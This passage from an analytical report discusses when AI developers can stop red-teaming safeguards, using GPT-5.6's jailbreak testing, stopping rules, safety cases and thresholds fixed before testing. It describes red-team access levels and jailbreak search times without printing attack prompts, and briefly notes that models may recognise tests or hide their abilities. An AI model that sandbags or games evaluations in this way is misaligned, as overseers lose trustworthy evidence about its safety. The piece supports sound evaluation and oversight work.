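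Yet OpenAI's own search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The company's red teamers could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, while the firms received feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack. The internal jailbreaks may not have been severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria for the firms, so the two results don't contradict each other. But anyone who saw only the firms' result would have been wrong to conclude that there were no jailbreaks left to find.

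OpenAI made a similar point on 9 September, when it revised the Astra card to warn that the absence of failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Readers should weigh that absence alongside the failures that remain, the model's awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring. Without a check such as planted flaws, a weak team's clean result also looks the same as a strong team's.

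### Rules for stopping

Developers could stop testing under several rules. The table applies some of them to GPT-5.6.

| Stop when... | GPT-5.6 | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The planned time and compute run out | Met, if the launch date set the limit | Has no connection to the flaws that remain |
| Testers find no universal jailbreak | Not met | May never be met, or may reward weak testers |
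| The developer has fixed every known jailbreak | Met for the firms' findings; OpenAI also worked to fix UK AISI's | Ignores similar attacks |
| Finding a jailbreak takes longer than a set time | OpenAI set no public limit; UK AISI often needed hours | Depends on the testers' skill and access |
| A written argument shows that the remaining risk is acceptable | OpenAI's judgement, mostly unpublished | Depends on who judges the argument |

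OpenAI in effect used the last rule, and developers' published safety policies broadly do too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early policies and found that each set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards were insufficient to manage the risks. Such a commitment is weak if the developer defines "insufficient" after seeing the results, because almost any result can then pass.

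#### Safety cases

A safety case is a more demanding version of the same idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long written them. The burden of proof is on the developer, who has to explain why the system is safe enough. A list of passed tests is not sufficient, because readers also need to know why those tests cover the ways the system could cause harm.

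*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers be able to give such an explanation before developing or deploying a system. It treats deployment as a matter of degree, from giving access to certain users to publishing a model's weights. By that standard, OpenAI's June preview and July release were different deployments. A safety case that was good enough for a small group of partners, whose participation OpenAI had disclosed to the government, might not have been good enough for a release to everyone.

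UK AISI has worked on the same problem for safeguards. In February 2025 it proposed core principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, and in May it published an example safety case. If a red team reports that it broke a safeguard in six hours, someone still has to decide whether six hours is acceptable. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the example safety case, addresses this difficulty, which GPT-5.6 later illustrated.

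For GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, a safety case would need to support at least these claims:

1. An attacker in the threat model needs the model's help for at least a certain length of time to cause catastrophic harm.
2. Finding a universal jailbreak without inside information takes such an attacker a certain amount of skilled work.
3. OpenAI would notice the jailbreak and close it before the attacker had got enough help.

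OpenAI published some evidence for each claim, but no figures that connect them. Its capability tests are relevant to how much help an attacker would need. UK AISI's results give a time only for well-informed experts. OpenAI described its enforcement and repair teams but didn't report how long they take to detect and fix a jailbreak. The internal Safeguards Report may fill these gaps, but outsiders can't check it. A safety case can be useful without being fully public, since an independent reviewer could read the confidential version, as METR did with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage.

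A developer's staff can write a persuasive safety case for a system they already want to release, and a weak step is easy to miss in a long document. Safety cases therefore need a reviewer who looks for weak steps and is free to reject the case. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI knew enough to find weak steps in the claim about attackers' effort, but the final decision was OpenAI's.

Developers have made similar commitments about the model's own behaviour. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of companies' policies, quotes a commitment by Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. The case had to identify the most immediate risks and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. Such a case would be harder to write than one about jailbreaks. A company can measure how long outsiders take to break a safeguard, but a model that recognises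 tests or hides its abilities can make the evidence unreliable.

#### Setting the threshold beforehand

A developer could make any of these rules stricter by deciding before the tests which results would delay the launch. For example, it might require that a returning team with grey-box access take at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and that the enforcement system flag the team within the first two hours. The 40-hour threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer would have to defend it before knowing the result, and the launch would be delayed if the team found a universal jailbreak in six hours.

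The threshold should also depend on what the model can do. Six hours might be acceptable for a model that only speeds up work a criminal could do anyway, but unacceptable for one that finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems by itself. This is a reason to finish the main capability tests before choosing the threshold for the safeguards, although capability and safeguard testing usually have to fit into the same few weeks.

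A common scale would make such thresholds easier to compare across companies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was working with industry partners on a shared system for rating jailbreaks. In its criteria for Astra, OpenAI already considers how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak allows and how much of the model's ability it preserves. UK AISI's result on GPT-5.6 would have been much easier to interpret with a rating that also recorded how many hours the testers spent, what they could see and whether account enforcement would have caught them.
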